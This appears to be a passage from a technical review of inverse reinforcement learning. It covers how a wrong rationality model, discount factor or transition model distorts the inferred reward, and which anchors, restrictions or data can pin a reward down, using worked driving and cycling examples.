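The discussion so far has assumed that the analyst's rationality model is correct. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out what happens when the model is wrong but the analyst has unlimited data. Under the stricter of their two standards, the inferred reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

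| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational, with ordinary values | A wrong β | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy, with soft values | A wrong β | A wrong β, and others with no simple description |

An inferred reward can meet the weaker standard and still be far from the true one. Suppose a driver chooses with β = 1 by day and β = 0.25 at night, and taking the wrong road lowers her reward by 1 unit at either time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 throughout infers that it lowers her reward by 1 unit by day and 0.25 at night. The inferred reward still favors the right road at both times, but it makes a mistake by day look four times as bad as the same mistake at night.

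Even the weaker standard fails for some reasonable people. In the earlier junction example, one road home is on the left and three slightly worse ones are on the right. A driver with soft values usually turns right, so an analyst who assumes ordinary values would conclude that right is the better turn.

Every model in the table fails both standards if it assumes the wrong γ or the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate also show that none of these models, even when correct, guarantees a reward that works after γ or the transition probabilities change, though changing only where people start is safe.

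### Small errors in the policy, large errors in the reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor γ need not give a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed γ is even slightly wrong, the analyst can't guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, except in environments where actions have no effect on the next state. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

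This happens because of reward shaping. Suppose the analyst assumes γ = 0.95. Adding 95 to the reward for driving to the square and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it then doesn't change the value of the route through the square, because 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. But if the driver's γ is really 0.94, the same change makes that route better by 95 − 0.94 × 100 = 1 unit. Changes ten times as large would make it better by 10 units, and under the analyst's γ, changes of any size fit the data equally well.

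A third result concerns errors in the policy, which are unavoidable when the analyst estimates it from a finite sample. Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the policy guarantees a small error in the reward only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. If the candidates include every reward of some fixed overall size, no model whose action probabilities change smoothly with the reward meets that condition. Any such model has rewards with nearly opposite rankings that produce arbitrarily similar policies.

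The simplest case is a driver who barely cares which road she takes. With β = 1, she takes the left road 50.25% of the time if its reward is higher by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if its reward is lower by 0.01. The two rewards are opposites, but an analyst would need about 160,000 independent choices for the difference in log score to reach two standard errors. Skalse and Abate do not find this case very worrying by itself, because they expect rewards so close to zero to be unlikely, both in the people observed and in what an algorithm infers. But excluding small rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a reward's shaping terms can be large while the rest of it is close to zero.

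These are worst-case results, and how much they matter depends on how flexible the reward is. A reward with four road features can't represent most shaping terms, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions may avoid their negative results. An analyst with a small model can refit it at several values of γ and see whether the ratios between the weights change. But if the reward has a separate constant for every one-way road, it can represent any undiscounted shaping, and the analyst can choose between the shaped versions only by using a prior or penalty on the constants.

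### Accuracy on observed behavior

Steinhardt and Evans make a less mathematical argument about latent variables, the parts of a model that nobody observes, such as values and beliefs. Fitting favors models that predict actions well, and a model that is very wrong about someone's values may predict their actions almost as accurately as one that is right.

Their example is a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. The log score can also favor this model. If it gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, it scores −0.056 nats per day, including the miss on the last day. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of her planning might give each day's action a probability of 0.93 and score −0.073. The model that is wrong about her values gets the better score,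 but it will still predict that she does the boring task if a shortcut to the goal opens up.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal should predict the details better, such as which boring tasks a person does and when. They call this reasonable but reply that simple models have outperformed ones with better theoretical motivation before. For example, language models that used only the preceding words got better log scores than models built on grammatical trees. One remedy that follows from the objection is to score separately the few decisions where the competing goals imply different actions. Steinhardt and Evans suggest something similar.

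Several kinds of modeling error can make a fitted reward attribute values to people that they don't hold. If a truck is too heavy for a bridge but the analyst lists crossing it as an available action, the driver will seem to dislike the bridge. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the model assumes she knew, she will seem to have wanted the walk. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes the same point about route models, where a state missing from the data can cause the fitted reward to reflect travelers' beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

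A planner that is too rigid also causes errors in the inferred reward. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task that takes 1 unit of effort, and who puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only random mistakes assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than that effort. When she does the task, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and the probability returns roughly to its starting value. A model that also allows biased discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

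Their hardest case is Bob, who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available to everyone. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in many imagined situations, yet he may be addicted or in denial. If so, we couldn't learn what he values even from unlimited data from new environments. Steinhardt and Evans mention the proposal to rely on choices people make after careful reflection, but note that nobody has a reliable way to turn this into an algorithm. Someone also has to decide which choices count as reflective, and can't do so from behavior alone.

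### What can determine the reward

Analysts can still narrow the set of possible rewards in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption that they can state and sometimes check.

The most common way to exclude shaping is to restrict the features. If the reward is a weight times minutes, and both the left turn and the road home from the square take ten minutes, the shaped rewards in the table are impossible, because they give two ten-minute drives different rewards. Restrictions don't always exclude shaping, however. Suppose a cycling model has one weight for meters climbed and another for meters descended. Climb minus descent is the same for every route between the same two places, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of −0.02 for climbing and 0 for descending predict the same routes between any two places as −0.01 for each. Their predictions differ when a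 cyclist chooses between two otherwise equal cafés, one 50 meters up and the other 50 meters down. The first pair predicts that 27% of cyclists will go uphill, and the second predicts 50%.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also help. Kang gives the exact condition, which amounts to this: no shaping term, except one that adds a constant, changes the reward of all the actions in a state equally. The condition fails if the state includes the time and every action takes five minutes, because the driver's choices then can't show whether the driver likes being on the road at 9:00 more than at 9:05.

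Economists often use an anchor action, one whose reward they know in every state. Call it a₀. The soft model then gives one linear equation per state:

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s)

Solving these equations gives every V, and the other rewards follow from

r(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In the junction example, an analyst who knows that the right turn is worth −2 and the road home from the square is worth −1 can work out that the left turn is worth exactly −1. An analyst who instead sets the road home to zero for convenience gets −2 for the left turn. The fit is still perfect, but this analyst predicts that 50%, rather than 73%, will turn left after the underpass opens. Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of anchor is "far from innocuous" for this reason.

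Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading serialized fiction. The anchor is to stop reading, and the reward is set to zero from then on. That assumption is plausible if what readers do instead is about equally attractive whenever they stop. It would be wrong if, for example, they tend to stop when a rival series releases a new episode.

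Watching people in more than one environment can replace an anchor. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant. In the example, seeing 73% of drivers turn left after the underpass opens rules out the other three rewards. This works only if drivers know about the change. If half still turn left because they haven't heard of the underpass, the analyst will infer −2 for the left turn, which is the same error the bad anchor produced.

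Data from several imperfect people can also narrow down the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward under which each person falls short of the best possible behavior by no more than a stated amount. Suppose one driver always takes the bridge and loses at most 1 unit by doing so, while another always takes the tunnel and loses at most 0.2. Then the tunnel is at most 1 unit better than the bridge and at most 0.2 worse. Adding a person never enlarges the set of rewards, and under some conditions it shrinks to the right set even though nobody behaves nearly optimally. A maximum entropy model fitted to the same people can retain a fixed error. However, the method needs valid limits on how badly people choose, and a reward that is equal everywhere satisfies all of them, so the analyst needs another criterion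 to choose within the set.

Finally, some questions have the same answer for every equivalent reward, and Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the analyst can answer these without an anchor. Suppose a toll lowers the reward of the left turn by 1 unit and does not change the transitions. All four rewards in the table then predict that 27% will turn left and that drivers will lose an average of 0.38 units under soft values. Even the log-policy reward gives the right answers, because subtracting the same toll from two equivalent rewards leaves them equivalent. The analyst still has to know how many units of reward a dollar is worth. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who urge caution about such predictions but find that important classes of them are robust.

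### Four conclusions and what each needs

From the easiest to the hardest to support, an analyst might conclude:

1. "This model predicts better here." This needs held-out data that match the intended use, rivals with the same information, and paired differences totaled by person or by place. It doesn't require the data to determine the reward, since equivalent rewards get the same score.

2. "This joint model is wrong." This needs a clear failure on a statistic chosen in advance, or a direct behavior model that predicts clearly better from the same information. The analyst also has to rule out a failed fit by running the same software on simulated data. The fault may lie in the reward, the rationality model, the transition probabilities or the recorded state.

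3. "This feature matters, given this planner." This needs a loss of held-out accuracy after the analyst removes the feature, along with any close substitutes, and refits the rest. A claim about the size of its weight also needs choices that separate it from the other weights, unlike climbing and descending between fixed places. If the result disappears under another plausible planner, the last three words of the conclusion are essential.

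4. "These weights are the person's reward." This needs a restriction or an anchor that outside evidence supports, and evidence about how the person plans that doesn't come from the same choices. It also needs correct predictions after a change in the environment that the person knows about, and a reason to think that her choices reflect what she wants, which Bob's may not. Agreement between fitting methods is no substitute, because methods that share an assumption can share its errors. The average correlation of 0.75 between two methods' rewards in the crossing game is therefore weak evidence for either. Rust had some of the right kind of evidence, since he knew what an engine replacement cost and could ask Zurcher which cost curves were plausible.
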